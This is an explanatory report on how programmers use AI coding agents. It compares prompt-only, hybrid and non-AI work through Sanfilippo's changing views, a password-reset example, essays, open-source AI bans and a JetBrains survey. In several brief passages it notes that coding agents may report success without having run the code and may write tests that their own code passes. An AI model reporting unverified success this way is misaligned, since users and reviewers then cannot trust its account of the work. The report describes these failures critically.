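# How Programmers Use AI: Prompt-Only, Hybrid and Non-AI Work, and Which Yields Better Code

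## Three ways of programming, with and without AI

A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text and code, and produces text or code in reply to a prompt. Some programmers have an LLM write an entire program, some ask it for individual functions or explanations, and some avoid LLMs entirely. On 21 April 2025 Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the database Redis, sorted these habits into three groups in a comment on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as antirez. The comment appeared in the thread *Why LLM-Powered Programming Is More Mech Suit Than Artificial Human*.

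Sanfilippo divided programmers into those who just want to prompt and leave the code to AI agents, those who use an LLM as a tool, and those who refuse AI. He counted himself among the tool users. He wrote code by hand, let the LLM write some too, and kept what made sense. He also used the model to explore programming and mathematics relevant to the task. His "golden rule" was to move code from the chat window into his project only after inspecting it, and to move it himself by cut and paste. In his view, tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code had a different goal. They let people create a project without much coding, paying more attention to what the program does than to how the code looks or what design it follows. He did not object to people working that way, but he believed that the tool users had "a real advantage over the other two".

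He said this judgement applied only if the human was a good coder, and only on that day, since "tomorrow it may change". His own view did change, and by July 2026 he was telling programmers on his blog, antirez, to control the ideas in their software instead of reading its code. His original comment is an accomplished programmer's opinion and contains no measurements, but it is specific enough to test.

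In this report, prompt-only programming means having an agent write the code and judging the result mostly by what the program does, without reading most of the code. Hybrid programming means using an LLM while reading its output and deciding what enters the program. The programmer may also write code. Non-AI programming means choosing to write code without an LLM. This differs from the no-AI condition of an experiment, whose participants may regularly use AI outside the experiment.

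### One password reset, three ways

Suppose a small web shop wants to let customers reset forgotten passwords. A customer types an email address, receives a link, follows it and picks a new password. OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, warns that this feature looks easy but is a common source of vulnerabilities. Hardly any of the protections it needs are visible when someone tries it and it works. The page must give the same reply, after the same delay, whether or not the address belongs to a customer, so that strangers can't find out who has an account. The link must contain a long random code, called a token, that works once and soon expires. The shop must also store the token securely and limit how many requests anyone can send for one account.

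A non-AI programmer does the whole job herself. She reads the shop's login code, decides where to store the tokens and how long they will last, writes the functions and the tests, and tries the link in a browser. She can still forget the time limit, and a colleague who reviews her change may not notice. But she made or missed every decision herself, so if customers lose their accounts, she can go back to the code and explain what she was thinking.

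A hybrid programmer who follows Sanfilippo's rule keeps a chat window beside the project. He might ask the LLM what a safe reset needs, settle the design himself, write the database part by hand and ask the model for the function that creates the token. The answer appears only in the chat, so the project hasn't changed yet. He reads it and notices, say, that the function uses an ordinary random-number generator when it needs a cryptographic one. He corrects the line, pastes the function in and runs the tests. The copying is tedious, but it makes him look at every block of code before adding it to the project.

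A prompt-only programmer types "add a password reset" into a coding agent. Some minutes later, the agent reports that the feature works. She requests a link, receives the email, sets a new password, logs in and moves on. If something had broken, she would have pasted the error message back into the agent. The agent made every design decision she did not mention, which is most of them, and wrote the tests that its own code passed. She has checked only the behaviour she thought to try. Her test would not reveal, for example, that the reset link is unsafe because it will still work next month. She is still responsible for the result, although she could not explain how it works.

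### What the agent does in those minutes

A coding agent is an LLM that can read and edit files, run commands and tests, and continue through many steps without a person approving each one. An LLM on its own can only return text, so it needs a program around it, called a harness, to carry out these actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness in OpenAI's Codex CLI works. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that runs commands on the computer. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool. When the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request. One instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of rounds.

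Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The password reset might go as follows. The agent searches the project for the login code and reads it. It adds a web page, an email and a table for tokens, then writes a few tests and runs them. One test fails because the link in the email points to a page that does not exist. The agent sends the error text to the model, which returns a corrected line. The agent edits the file and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model returns its closing message.

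The ability to run code and react to the outcome separates an agent from a chat window. The programmer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, calls it the defining capability. But the agent can correct only the faults that a check in its loop detects. If no test checks whether an old token still works, the agent sees no error and leaves the fault in place. Willison (2025) points out in *Vibe engineering* that if a project has no tests at all, an agent may report success without having tried the code. The loop can also end without any outside check that the work is done. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the model stops work on an ordinary request when it judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context.

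Long tasks add another weakness. The text grows with every round, and a model can take in only a limited amount at once, so the harness eventually replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Even a programmer who thought to ask for tokens that expire after an hour could lose the requirement this way. Anthropic therefore advises putting lasting rules in a separate file that the agent loads at the start of each session.

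A programmer can also supervise the agent more closely. Claude Code's manual mode asks for approval before each file edit and command, and its planning mode produces a proposal without changing the source files. In automatic mode, the default for terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier screens most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking. A programmer can approve every action without reading any of the code, or let the agent run unattended for an hour and then review every change. People call both practices "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks or approves work before it takes effect.

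These tools were new when Sanfilippo wrote, and the product he was judging was about two months old. According to Willison's essay, Claude Code came out in February 2025, Codex CLI in April and Google's Gemini CLI in June.

### Who writes the code, and who reads it

Sanfilippo's labels cover both who writes the code and who reads it. In his account, the people who hand the writing to agents also watch only the result, but another team could have agents write all the code and still review it. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, lists separate rules for writing and reviewing at the security company StrongDM, where one team works under both: humans must not write code, and humans must not review code. The team relies on written specifications and test scenarios to steer its agents. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026)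 places this practice at the top of Dan Shapiro's five-level scale, a level he calls the "dark factory" after plants where robots work with the lights off. The article argues that the practice upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

Vibe coding gives the same two answers with a much simpler setup. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a February 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduces. Karpathy described accepting every change, no longer reading the diffs (which show the changed lines), and pasting in error messages without comment, which usually fixed the fault. The code grew beyond his usual comprehension. He called this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", a qualification missing from much of the later debate.

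People soon began to apply the term "vibe coding" to any code that an LLM had helped to write. Willison (2025) objected to this in March 2025, in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, and Fowler (2026) was still objecting in May 2026, in *Vibe Coding*. Some studies use the term for any work in which an agent wrote nearly all the lines, whether or not a person read them, so their findings may not apply to prompt-only programming.

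In February 2026, Karpathy proposed calling the professional version "agentic engineering". In his post, which gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) copies in full, the term means that the programmer almost never writes code directly, but directs agents that do and oversees them without accepting lower quality. In Osmani's *Agentic Engineering* (2026), the person writes a plan and breaks it into tasks, the agent implements them, and the person reviews each change as strictly as a colleague's pull request (a proposed set of changes that others can review before it joins the project). Fowler (2026), in *Agentic Programming*, prefers the title's term and distinguishes the practice from code completion, where an LLM helps write code inside the programmer's editor.

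| | Non-AI | Hybrid, by chat and paste | Agentic engineering with full review | Prompt-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs | Person | Person, perhaps after asking the LLM | Person, perhaps with the agent's help | Mostly the agent |
| Who writes | Person | Person and LLM | Agent | Agent |
| Who reads | Person, perhaps a colleague | Person, before pasting | Person, before accepting the change | Nobody, or somebody in small part |
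| Who tests | Person | Person | Agent runs tests; person checks them | Agent runs tests; person tries the program |
| Who answers for it | Person | Person | Person | Person, without knowing the code |

A programmer who has an agent write all the code but reviews every change does not fit Sanfilippo's split well. She resembles the people who prompt, because the agent produced every line, but she reads the code as Sanfilippo does. His golden rule would exclude her, since an agent edits the project's files directly and leaves nothing to paste. Yet she meets the rule's purpose later, when she decides whether to commit the changes, that is, to record them in the repository, which holds the project's files and their history. A month before Sanfilippo's comment, Willison had argued that if a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else, the work is software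 development, regardless of the LLM's part in it. She is also a hybrid programmer under the definition given earlier, because she reads the code.

Agentic engineering does not specify how much of the code a programmer must read. Osmani wants a review of every diff. Karpathy asks for "oversight", which could mean less. In an August 2026 announcement of a Python library, which appears in Willison, *64 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”*, Graham Dumpleton wrote that an AI assistant had produced every line of the code and documentation, and that this was not vibe coding. He argued that he had long experience of the problem, knew what the result had to be and directed the assistant towards it. That is a good reason to expect better code than a novice would get from the same agent, but it does not show how much of the code he read, because a person can control a design closely while reading little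 of the code.

Willison's review habits changed during 2026. In May, Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, admitted with some discomfort that he no longer reviewed every line the agents wrote, even for production software. He compared this to using a service built by another team in the same company, where one reads the documentation and opens the code only when something goes wrong. But he noted that, unlike a team, Claude Code has no reputation to lose and cannot answer for its mistakes. He also worried that each time unreviewed code worked, it would become easier to trust the agent at the wrong moment. In September, after AI models had audited his data-publishing tool Datasette for security faults, Willison and a colleague, Alex Garcia, spent almost a week working on and reviewing the fixes. For most of them, one person created the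 test that exposed the fault and the other made the repair, so that two people looked at each issue.

So the same programmer can leave most of the code for a routine feature unread and, a few months later, read a security fix closely. Sanfilippo's categories of programmers work better as categories of tasks.

### What would make the code better

Sanfilippo wrote that close collaboration between human and LLM "produces the best results possible", but did not say by what measure. "Better code" can mean at least five things, and a way of working may improve one while making another worse.

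A program is correct if it does what it should. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the international standard on the quality of software products, defines functional correctness as the capability to provide accurate results to the intended users. For the shop, this means that a customer who follows the link can set a new password for their own account. Tests can check much of this automatically, so correctness is the easiest of the five to measure and the one an agent's loop helps with most.

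Security means that a program gives people only the access they are authorised to have, to paraphrase the summary in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*. A program can give correct results and still be insecure. With the token that never expires, every honest customer gets the right result, but anyone who finds an old email can take over the account. Researchers often look for such faults with static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it, which finds some kinds of weakness but misses others.

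Maintainability is how easily people can understand, correct and extend the code later. arc42 defines it as the effectiveness and efficiency with which "the intended maintainers" can modify a product. By 2026 many of those maintainers are AI agents. Fowler thinks tidy code still matters, because badly structured code is hard even for an LLM to change, but he allows that stronger models may one day be able to handle code however badly it is structured.

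The standard's nine quality characteristics do not include fit to the intended design. Suppose the shop already has one module that sends all its email, and the agent writes a separate mailer for the password reset. The new code may be correct, secure and neat, but still be in the wrong place. An outsider has trouble seeing the fault because the design may exist only in people's heads. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted by Willison, says that people rarely write down a project's common understanding of its concepts and boundaries in one place. That understanding is partly in conversations and code review, and an agent that searches the files will not find those parts. Measuring fit therefore requires a judge who knows what the designers wanted.

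A programmer's understanding of code is separate from the code itself. Two teams could run identical password-reset code when only one has anyone who can explain it. In 2025, Willison's rule was that he would not commit code to his repository if he could not explain exactly what it did. A difference in understanding may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, and studies that examine only the finished code cannot detect it. Someone has to question the programmer or watch them fix a fault.

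A study that counts passing tests therefore covers correctness but not the other four measures. Programming time is a separate outcome. The ISO/IEC standard includes "performance efficiency", but that refers to how quickly the program runs and what resources it uses. Speed in writing code is useful, but it is easy to mistake for the whole benefit. James Shore, whom Willison also quotes, calculates the effect on maintenance. If a team doubles its output and each piece costs the same to maintain, its maintenance bill doubles. If each piece also costs twice as much to maintain, the bill quadruples. To keep the bill level, the team would have to halve the maintenance cost of each piece.

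## Why programmers delegate, inspect or refuse

Sanfilippo gave up his own golden rule in less than nine months. He explained his reasons on his blog at each stage and kept recording details that counted against his argument at the time, which makes his posts more useful than most. People in all three of his groups have published their reasons. These essays are good evidence of why programmers work as they do but much weaker evidence about the code, so their reasoning needs to be tested independently of the author's reputation.

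### How Sanfilippo stopped believing in reading code

In July 2025 he was still telling readers of antirez to avoid coding agents and editors with built-in agents. He wrote that LLMs were "good amplifiers and bad one-man-band workers", and that on anything difficult, LLMs working alone produced fragile programs that were larger and more complicated than necessary. He made an exception for tests and for throwaway utilities of a few hundred lines.

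He objected partly because some tools showed the model only fragments of a project, which he thought ruined its answers. He preferred to paste in large parts of the code himself, along with any relevant papers and everything he knew about the problem, including solutions that would look good but were bad. Moving code by hand also made him follow every step. He recommended Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. He expected the advice to go out of date, and promised to be the first to switch once agents did superb work.

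He switched quickly, writing on antirez on 11 January 2026 that for most projects it no longer made sense to write the code oneself, except for fun. He had just finished several jobs by prompting and inspecting the code "from time to time". Claude Code had tracked down intermittent failures in the Redis tests. In five minutes it had also written a 700-line C library that runs a type of model for turning text into numbers, and the library was only 15% slower than PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework. When he gave it the design document for changes he had already made to Redis, it reproduced his work in about 20 minutes. This is nearly a controlled comparison because he and the agent did the same job, but the agent started with a finished design, so the result shows how fast it can write code once somebody has worked out what to write.

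Others noticed a change at about the same time. In *November Inflection* (2026), on Martin Fowler's website, a programmer with almost four decades of experience recalls last writing code by hand in late 2025, around when Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

By the end of January Sanfilippo was calling his new method "automatic programming", which he defined on antirez by contrast with vibe coding. The programmer steers the LLM throughout, sometimes down to how a single function should work, so that the program follows the programmer's own idea of it. Sanfilippo argued that he could call the code his because the same LLM gives very different results depending on who guides it. A few days later Karpathy proposed the name "agentic engineering" for much the same practice.

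The definition did not settle how much of the code the person should read. Sanfilippo answered that on 13 July 2026, in a post on antirez titled "Control the ideas, not the code". Many programmers, he wrote, now achieve less than they could because they look at the code. He gave three reasons:

- **Volume.** He asked how anyone is supposed to review 5,000 lines every day. Over eight hours that would mean about ten lines a minute, without a break and with no time for anything else.
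- **The models' strengths.** LLMs write very good code at the scale of a single function and are weaker at large ideas, though improving. Someone who reads line by line is therefore checking the part that needs the least help. Sanfilippo would rather tell the agent what design he wants, ask it how a part works and judge whether that is the right model.
- **The length of the day.** Every hour of reading is an hour not spent on testing, on new optimisations or on deciding what the software should become.

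Another programmer, Matteo Collina, had asked him whether he checked all the AI-generated code for Redis, and he admitted that he did. He called the work "mostly pointless", and increasingly so with the newest models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He kept doing it out of respect for users, many of whom open the Redis files and change them by hand. He was then preparing a change that would halve the memory used by one Redis data type. He expected the two models to find far more errors in it than he would, but he planned to read it anyway. If he had felt free to skip the review, he would have spent the time on testing and on writing a file that described each data structure in ordinary language.

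Sanfilippo had one doubt, about young programmers who lack the experience to form a mental model of a program. He did not know whether they would need to understand code in detail, but he thought they should learn to write it, for example by building a small interpreter or database. He thought checking an LLM's JavaScript for a customer's website would waste their time. He raises this doubt only at the end of the post, but it is more serious than that placement suggests. He can control ideas without reading code because he spent decades writing it, and he does not explain how anyone would acquire that ability through his new method.

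Later that month Sanfilippo compared the programmer's new job with that of Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel but soon almost stopped writing code and came to direct the project through the maintainers of its parts. Sanfilippo wrote on antirez that Torvalds does not examine every patch line by line, and that a programmer who directs agents shouldn't either. The comparison has the same weakness that Willison admitted in his own comparison of an agent to another team in the company, which is that an agent can't be held accountable. Torvalds can skip a patch because a maintainer he trusts will have to answer for it.

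By mid-November 2026 he had published nothing further about programming method, judging by the list of posts on antirez.

### What reading still catches

Some of the best evidence against the July post comes from Sanfilippo's own account of adding an array data type to Redis, published on antirez in May 2026. He spent the first month on a specification, working by hand at first and then with Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex. In the second month he used "automatic programming" to write the code and reviewed it constantly. Although everything worked by then and the tests were extensive, he still read all the code line by line and found "many small inefficiencies or design errors". He rewrote many modules, some by hand and some with AI. The project took four months, about as long as he might have needed without an LLM, but he built something more ambitious. He concluded that high-quality systems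 programming still required him to be fully involved.

Two months later he called that kind of reading mostly pointless. Newer models had come out in between, so he may have been right both times. Comparing what he found by reading the later Redis code with what the AI reviews found would settle it, but he never published that comparison. He said only that he still changed code he disliked, and that much of this was a matter of taste.

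The array code passed its tests but still had faults. One reason this can happen, according to a June post on antirez, is that tests can run every line of a program without putting it through every possible state. For example, a test of the web shop's password reset asks for one link, follows it and sets a new password, which may run every line of the feature. But a customer might ask for a second link before the first email arrives. The test never creates that situation, so it can't show whether the first link still works. If the same agent wrote the feature and the tests, it probably left the case out of both for the same reason.

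Design can also drift during the work. On antirez, Sanfilippo describes agents that make errors, start small, add features gradually and change the design many times as limitations appear. Each change can leave something behind, such as a function that nothing uses any more or a second way of doing something the program already did. His remedy is to ask the agent how the design works, but an explanation of the main design may omit these leftovers, and he would have to open the files to find out.

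Programmers who delegate can also lose their understanding of the program. In *I'm done using AI*, Brett Codes (2026), a lead engineer, describes connecting Claude Code to a list of work tickets and having it build a substantial project. Brett didn't edit a line, and could no longer say precisely how things worked without asking the AI. Researchers have measured losses of this kind in experiments. Sanfilippo's plain-language design file partly addresses the problem, since a programmer who reads it can decide how the software should develop. It would help less when the program is failing because the code departs from the file.

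Whether programmers read AI-generated code also affects other people. The webpack *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to that web development tool to read all LLM-generated code before they ask anyone else to review it. If they don't, a maintainer is the first person to read the change and has to do the work the contributor skipped. Programmers working alone have no reviewer to consider, which may be why so many of the stories about accepting AI code unread come from solo developers.

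### Could tests and AI reviewers do the reading?

In *I don't write code anymore*, Jason McCreary (2026), a programmer with 25 years' experience, describes trying nearly every way of working with AI within a year. In late 2025 he was copying snippets into his projects by hand, much as Sanfilippo had. In early 2026 he wrote the tests himself and told the AI to make them pass. By spring the AI was writing the tests too, and he reviewed everything before merging it. He also kept having the code reworked to look like his own, which he now considers a lot of effort for little value. By summer he had stopped reviewing code. He built two PHP testing tools this way, one of them during a four-hour flight, and says he has barely looked at the code of either.

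Instead of reading the code himself, he relies on tests, static analysis and automatic checks that run on every change, all of which he had before he used AI. To check the tests themselves, he sets "adversarial agents" to look for holes in the code and in the test coverage. He quotes Robert Martin, a well-known author on programming practice, who also reads none of his agents' code and surrounds the agents with "extreme constraints". One of these is mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately introduces small faults into a program and checks whether any test fails. If none does, the tests weren't checking that part. Mutation testing is a good way to catch weak tests that agents write for their own code, though it can't supply a test for a requirement that never made it into the program.

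Human reading is not a very reliable check either. Glyph argues in *What Is Code Review For?* that human perception limits what reviewers can catch. They miss bugs they are not looking for, miss bugs they are looking for when the same one keeps recurring, and lose attention when they have to stay alert all the time. Glyph, who refuses generative AI, recommends deterministic tools for any type of error that a team needs to catch reliably. Agents make the problem worse by adding volume. marvinh.dev's *DDoS'ing the human brain* compares the programmer's head to a server flooded with requests, and its author reports being both more productive and more exhausted.

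A second LLM doesn't get tired, but it may miss the same faults as the first. Database specialist Brent Ozar's most important advice in *Miscellaneous Thoughts About Building Stuff with AI in July 2026* (Ozar, 2026) is to alternate between vendors so that no model reviews its own work. Suppose, for illustration, that two models each miss one fault in five. If their misses are unrelated, only one fault in 25 gets past both, but if they miss the same faults, one in five still does. Real pairs of models presumably fall somewhere between, and Ozar states a preference without measuring the effect.

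In his June post, Sanfilippo describes a different type of check. He writes a plain-language list of things to try, and before each release an agent works through it as a human tester would, paying special attention to whatever the latest commits could have affected. To test the new Redis arrays, he had an agent build a large application on top of them and simulate days of use by many people. He says testers used to have to do such work by hand and mostly skipped it.

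These checks fail in different places, as the password reset illustrates:

| Check | A fault it could find | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the agent wrote | The link leads to a missing page | An old link still works after the customer requests a new one |
| Static analysis | The token comes from an ordinary random-number generator | The token lasts a month when the shop wanted an hour |
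| An agent that uses the shop as a customer would | The confirmation page is confusing on a phone | The database stores the tokens in readable form |
| An LLM that reviews the code | Two simultaneous requests can use the same token | The change breaks a rule that nobody wrote down |
| A person who reads the code | The agent built a second mailer beside the existing one | A small slip, on its tenth appearance |

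Sanfilippo and McCreary have a reasonable case for relying on automatic checks to find bugs. Several checks that fail in different ways could well find more bugs than one tired person reading 5,000 lines. Their case is weaker for judging whether code fits the intended design, since much of that design may be unwritten. Sanfilippo's solution is to write it down, and the better a team does that, the less code anyone needs to read. But people often discover what they wanted only when they see something different. While reviewing the array code, Sanfilippo realised that a basic choice in his specification was wrong, and he redesigned the structure.

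McCreary also trusts that he can fix things when they break, and says this is where his experience from 25 years of writing code still matters. He does not promise better code. He writes that AI gets to "it works" faster than a person, but adds, "Maybe not 'better' than you."

### Refusal for the sake of the code

The programmer who blogs as purplesyringa refuses to use LLMs because of their effect on the program. In *Don't call yourself an artisanal programmer* (2026), purplesyringa criticizes a popular division between "serious" engineers, who care about results, and "artisanal" coders, who enjoy the process. Under this division, purplesyringa counts as artisanal for not using LLMs, but cares most about reliability.

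purplesyringa argues that someone who designs a program slowly from the ground up knows that it is correct, and that any remaining mistake is a typo. Unit tests, LLM reviews and provers (programs that check mathematical proofs about code) can show that the code is "99% right", but purplesyringa also wants it to be optimal, readable and maintainable, and not to depend on undocumented behaviour in other software. That takes a "deep connection to code", and an LLM cuts the programmer off from the low-level details that matter.

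Much of this is convincing. The missing one per cent is largely what tests seldom measure, and a programmer who has worked through every detail is well placed to notice that a function relies on another program's accidental behaviour. Sanfilippo partly agrees. In June he wrote that automatic programming produces code that is less well structured and more complex than the best hand-written software, but that, when well managed, it usually beats merely decent code.

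The weak step in this argument is from feeling certain to being correct. Careful programmers have always shipped bugs they were sure weren't there. Sanfilippo knows his C code about as closely as anyone could, yet in July 2025 he reported that Gemini and Claude had found bugs he had introduced into a new Redis data type, before any user encountered them. Even if close contact with the details is a reason to write code by hand, it doesn't justify refusing an AI review afterwards, when the programmer already knows every line and can ignore bad advice.

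NLnet Labs, a Dutch developer of internet infrastructure software, has put that distinction into its rules. Its *LLM Policy*, revised in June 2026, requires a human to write all code and documentation. Contributors may still use LLMs for analysis and review, provided that they verify the model's findings and disclose its use when they contact the project. A programmer who followed these rules would not fit neatly into any of Sanfilippo's groups, because she would use AI to review work but not to write it.

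### Refusal on other grounds

Brett's reasons are mostly different. Brett had used the tools seriously for more than a year, after managers came back from a conference and required it, and does not dispute what they can do. The big project got done faster than Brett could have managed alone, and Brett "barely had to think". Brett's job then became reviewing and testing whatever the agent produced, but Brett considered the amount impossible to review. Brett describes becoming lazy and depressed and no longer learning.

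Brett's claim is about how the work affects the programmer, so a better model would not resolve the problem and might make it worse by leaving even less to think about. The claim also bears on agentic engineering, because Brett was at least nominally reviewing code when he began to lose skill, and reading other people's code all day is not the same as writing it. But Brett describes only his own experience in one job, where managers were pressing for output, and Sanfilippo finds the pleasure of building "still there, untouched".

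Brett's one claim about the code is that building with AI leads to worse software. Brett argues that good software depends on how much its makers care about it, and Brett had stopped caring. That is plausible, but the essay gives no example of a product that got worse.

Brett's other objections concern the data centres, their water use and training on "stolen sources". No result about code quality could settle these, because a programmer might accept that agents write excellent code and still refuse to pay for one.

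In *Reasons to dislike AI coding*, Lee (2026) lists common objections and answers most of them. Some programmers object that software is art. Lee replies that customers pay for outcomes, and that a program gives its users the same outcome however it was made. That is true of two identical programs, but whether the different methods produce equivalent programs is in question. Others object that AI takes jobs. Lee replies that the job was always to deliver valuable software, and that demand increases as the work becomes more efficient. Demand has grown this way before in computing, but Lee is predicting that it will do so again, and individual programmers can still lose their jobs even if total demand grows.

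Lee has more sympathy for programmers who feel like "meat proxies", passing machine-written tasks to a machine that writes code. He quotes Karl Marx, who in the 1850s described workers reduced to the "conscious linkages" of an automatic system. Lee blames the way society organises production rather than the technology. Some people object that software engineering means applying expert rules, which an LLM does not do. Lee replies that many programmers have copied code from a website or magazine and adjusted it until it worked. He says those who distrust the big AI companies could use academic or community models. A reader commented under the post that programmers learned the concepts by reading and writing code, a point Lee's list leaves out.

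Sanfilippo shares several of these worries. In January he wrote that he did not want AI to succeed economically, that he worried about people who would lose their jobs, and that he feared a few companies might end up controlling the technology. But he did not think refusing to use AI would prevent any of this, and he advised doubters to test the tools for weeks before judging them.

### A reluctant case against writing code by hand

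David Copeland concludes in *Why Even Write Code in a Professional Context?* (2026) that writing code by hand no longer makes sense in a professional workplace. He says he hates that conclusion and wishes he had retired before all this happened.

Copeland imagines AI as a black box that takes in a software system and a description of a change, and returns the changed system. If the structure of the code matters, the team can give the box its quality rules, run a static analyser on the result, and send the work back until it passes. If the code is still worse than a good programmer's, he thinks the difference is too small to matter, because coding is a small part of what decides whether software succeeds. Teams select features and settle what each must include before they build anything, and he argues that the biggest gains come from rejecting worthless projects and requirements. He adds that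 a badly structured program can still make money.

Managers have always wanted software built faster. In the past, programmers could honestly reply that cutting corners rarely helped and often slowed the work down. AI now offers a credible way to go much faster, and Copeland doubts that the better quality of hand-written code makes up for the delay. He adds that what programmers call quality is usually familiarity, meaning that the code looks the way they expect.

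He is right that programmers overrate their own part, but two of his premises are in tension. If sloppy code used to slow delivery, then the state of the code does affect output, though only later, when somebody has to change it. The black box takes the existing system as one of its inputs, so each change it makes becomes part of the input for the next. We would need measurements to know whether AI-written code slows later work in the same way, because his argument doesn't settle it.

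His point about selection also applies to speed. If the choice of features matters far more than the coding, faster coding can't add much value either, and it might lead a team to build worthless features it would once have rejected. He can still argue that when two methods produce nearly the same result, a business will take the cheaper one. That seems sound for much commercial software, but less convincing for a database or an encryption library, where one subtle fault can cost more than years of programmers' wages.

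Copeland's essay argues only against *writing* code by hand, so a programmer could accept all of it, have an agent write every line, and still read every line.

### Projects that bar AI-written contributions

Some open-source projects ban AI-written code. In November 2026, Open Source Says No, a website that tracks such rules, listed 22 projects with bans, including the browser engine Servo and the photo manager Immich.

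The programming language Zig has some of the strictest rules. Its *Code of Conduct* bans posting LLM-generated code or prose, or paraphrases of it, in the project's own spaces. Participants also may not use an LLM to fix spelling, translate, find bugs or brainstorm ideas that they then share, and they may not discuss chatbot services there. People who don't write English are welcome to post in their own language.

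In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026), Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation explains why Zig bans LLM-written contributions. Zig receives more pull requests than its core team can handle, and helping a newcomer fix a change often takes a maintainer longer than writing it alone. The team helps anyway, because some newcomers become trusted colleagues who contribute for years. Cro compares this to poker, where you play the person and not the cards. Someone who submits an LLM's work may never learn the code well enough to justify the team's effort, and may not be able to discuss a fault found after the merge.

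Most of the LLM-based submissions Zig received were bad. Some did not compile. Some newcomers submitted 10,000-line changes as their first contribution, and others denied using an LLM while repeating its mistaken answers to reviewers' questions. Cro calls this misuse of the tool and accepts that someone could in theory use an LLM and be a valid contributor, but he considers it irrational to bet on LLM users when plenty of other people are willing to help.

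So the ban mainly concerns how reviewers use their time. An agent that wrote flawless code would remove many of Cro's complaints, but it would not give the project any new colleagues. The policy does have a drawback. Willison (2026) reports that the developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript that is written in Zig and that Anthropic bought in December 2025, made Bun compile four times faster by changing their copy of the Zig compiler. They said they did not plan to offer the change to Zig because of the ban. A core contributor to Zig then explained why the project would not have accepted it anyway.

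The *Generative AI Policy* of elementary OS, a Linux-based operating system, bans generative AI in code, documentation, issue reports and artwork, but allows machine translation in discussions. The policy cites a possible loss of quality, the difficulty of claiming copyright or proving that the model has not infringed someone else's, and ethical concerns that include environmental damage and the devaluing of labour. Better models might resolve the concern about quality, but not the others.

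Better tools put pressure on bans that rest on quality alone. The QEMU project, which develops a program that emulates computer hardware, had long declined any contribution believed to derive from AI. In May 2026, Bonzini (2026), a maintainer, proposed relaxing this rule in a patch titled *docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions*, arguing that a blanket ban was easy to maintain only while LLM output was rarely usable by itself. Open Source Says No still listed the ban in October.

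A ban on AI-assisted contributions also isn't evidence of how a project's own developers work, so two projects on the list can't serve as examples of non-AI programming. The search engine Meilisearch applies its rule to "external contributions". The maintainer of the other project, a collection of add-ons for Claude, turned against AI-assisted pull requests after too many of them arrived.

### The limits of testimony

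The programmers quoted here chose to publish, and they have more reason to do so after a change of mind, a resignation or a bad month than after an ordinary year of using an LLM for tests and writing the rest by hand. Nearly all of them also have decades of experience writing code by hand, so their essays offer little evidence about how delegation works for people who started with agents.

Few of the writers measured anything. Sanfilippo came closest with DwarfStar, his program for running LLMs on personal computers, whose model code AI wrote "in a completely automated way". He compared its correctness with that of other systems and found more errors in some of them. Elsewhere he relies on estimates, such as "hours instead of weeks" for the January tasks. McCreary reports that his tools work, but he has barely looked at their code and can't say whether it is easy to maintain. Brett also made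 no comparison to support his belief that AI makes software worse.

Programmers' own experiences, good or bad, are a poor guide to whether to use AI. In a passage in Digital Humanities Now's *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), Armin Ronacher recalls barely sleeping for two months while he prompted Claude. He felt great about quite a few of the tools he built, then realised that he did not use them or that they did not work as he had thought. Glyph, a refuser, calls a run of extremely bad experiences with the technology "barely even anecdata" in *I Think I’m Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, and admits to having no compelling evidence against programmers whose experiences were better.

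The way programmers work does not always reflect what they think of it. The essay *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) reports that some managers set quotas for how much of an employee's code AI must generate, and that employees who fall short risk a poor performance review. A programmer under such a quota may delegate simply to meet it.

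## Surveys of how code gets written

Essays by programmers can't show how common each way of working is. The best figures come from JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, which draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in May–July 2026. The company sells code editors and AI tools for programmers. It asked what percentage of the code each person had produced for work in the previous month fell into three categories:

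- "fully generated by AI agents", which averaged about 47%
- "written by you with some AI assistance", about 38%
- "fully written by you without any AI assistance", about 27%

More than half of the developers wrote less than 20% of their code without AI, and one in five wrote none without it. But only about 22% had agents generate more than 80% of their code, so having agents write all of it is a minority practice, at least at work.

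### Why the averages add up to 112%

Respondents chose from 0%, 1–20%, 21–40% and so on up to 81–99% and 100%, and JetBrains used the midpoint of each range to calculate the averages. As a result, one person's answers can add up to more or less than 100%. Suppose agents wrote 45% of a developer's code, she wrote 30% with AI assistance, and she wrote the other 25% alone. Her answers would be counted as 50.5%, 30.5% and 30.5%, a total of 111.5%.

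JetBrains attributes the excess to these ranges and adds that people's reports may be inaccurate. The ranges can't fully explain it, because if a person's real shares add up to 100%, the midpoints total at most 111.5%. An average of 112% would require nearly everybody to hit that maximum, and in one group of developers the total is about 120%. Some people must have given shares that overlap. JetBrains removed responses only if the lowest values in the chosen ranges added up to more than 150%, or the highest to less than 80%. A developer who picked 41–60% for all three categories stayed in the sample, even though those shares total at least 123%.

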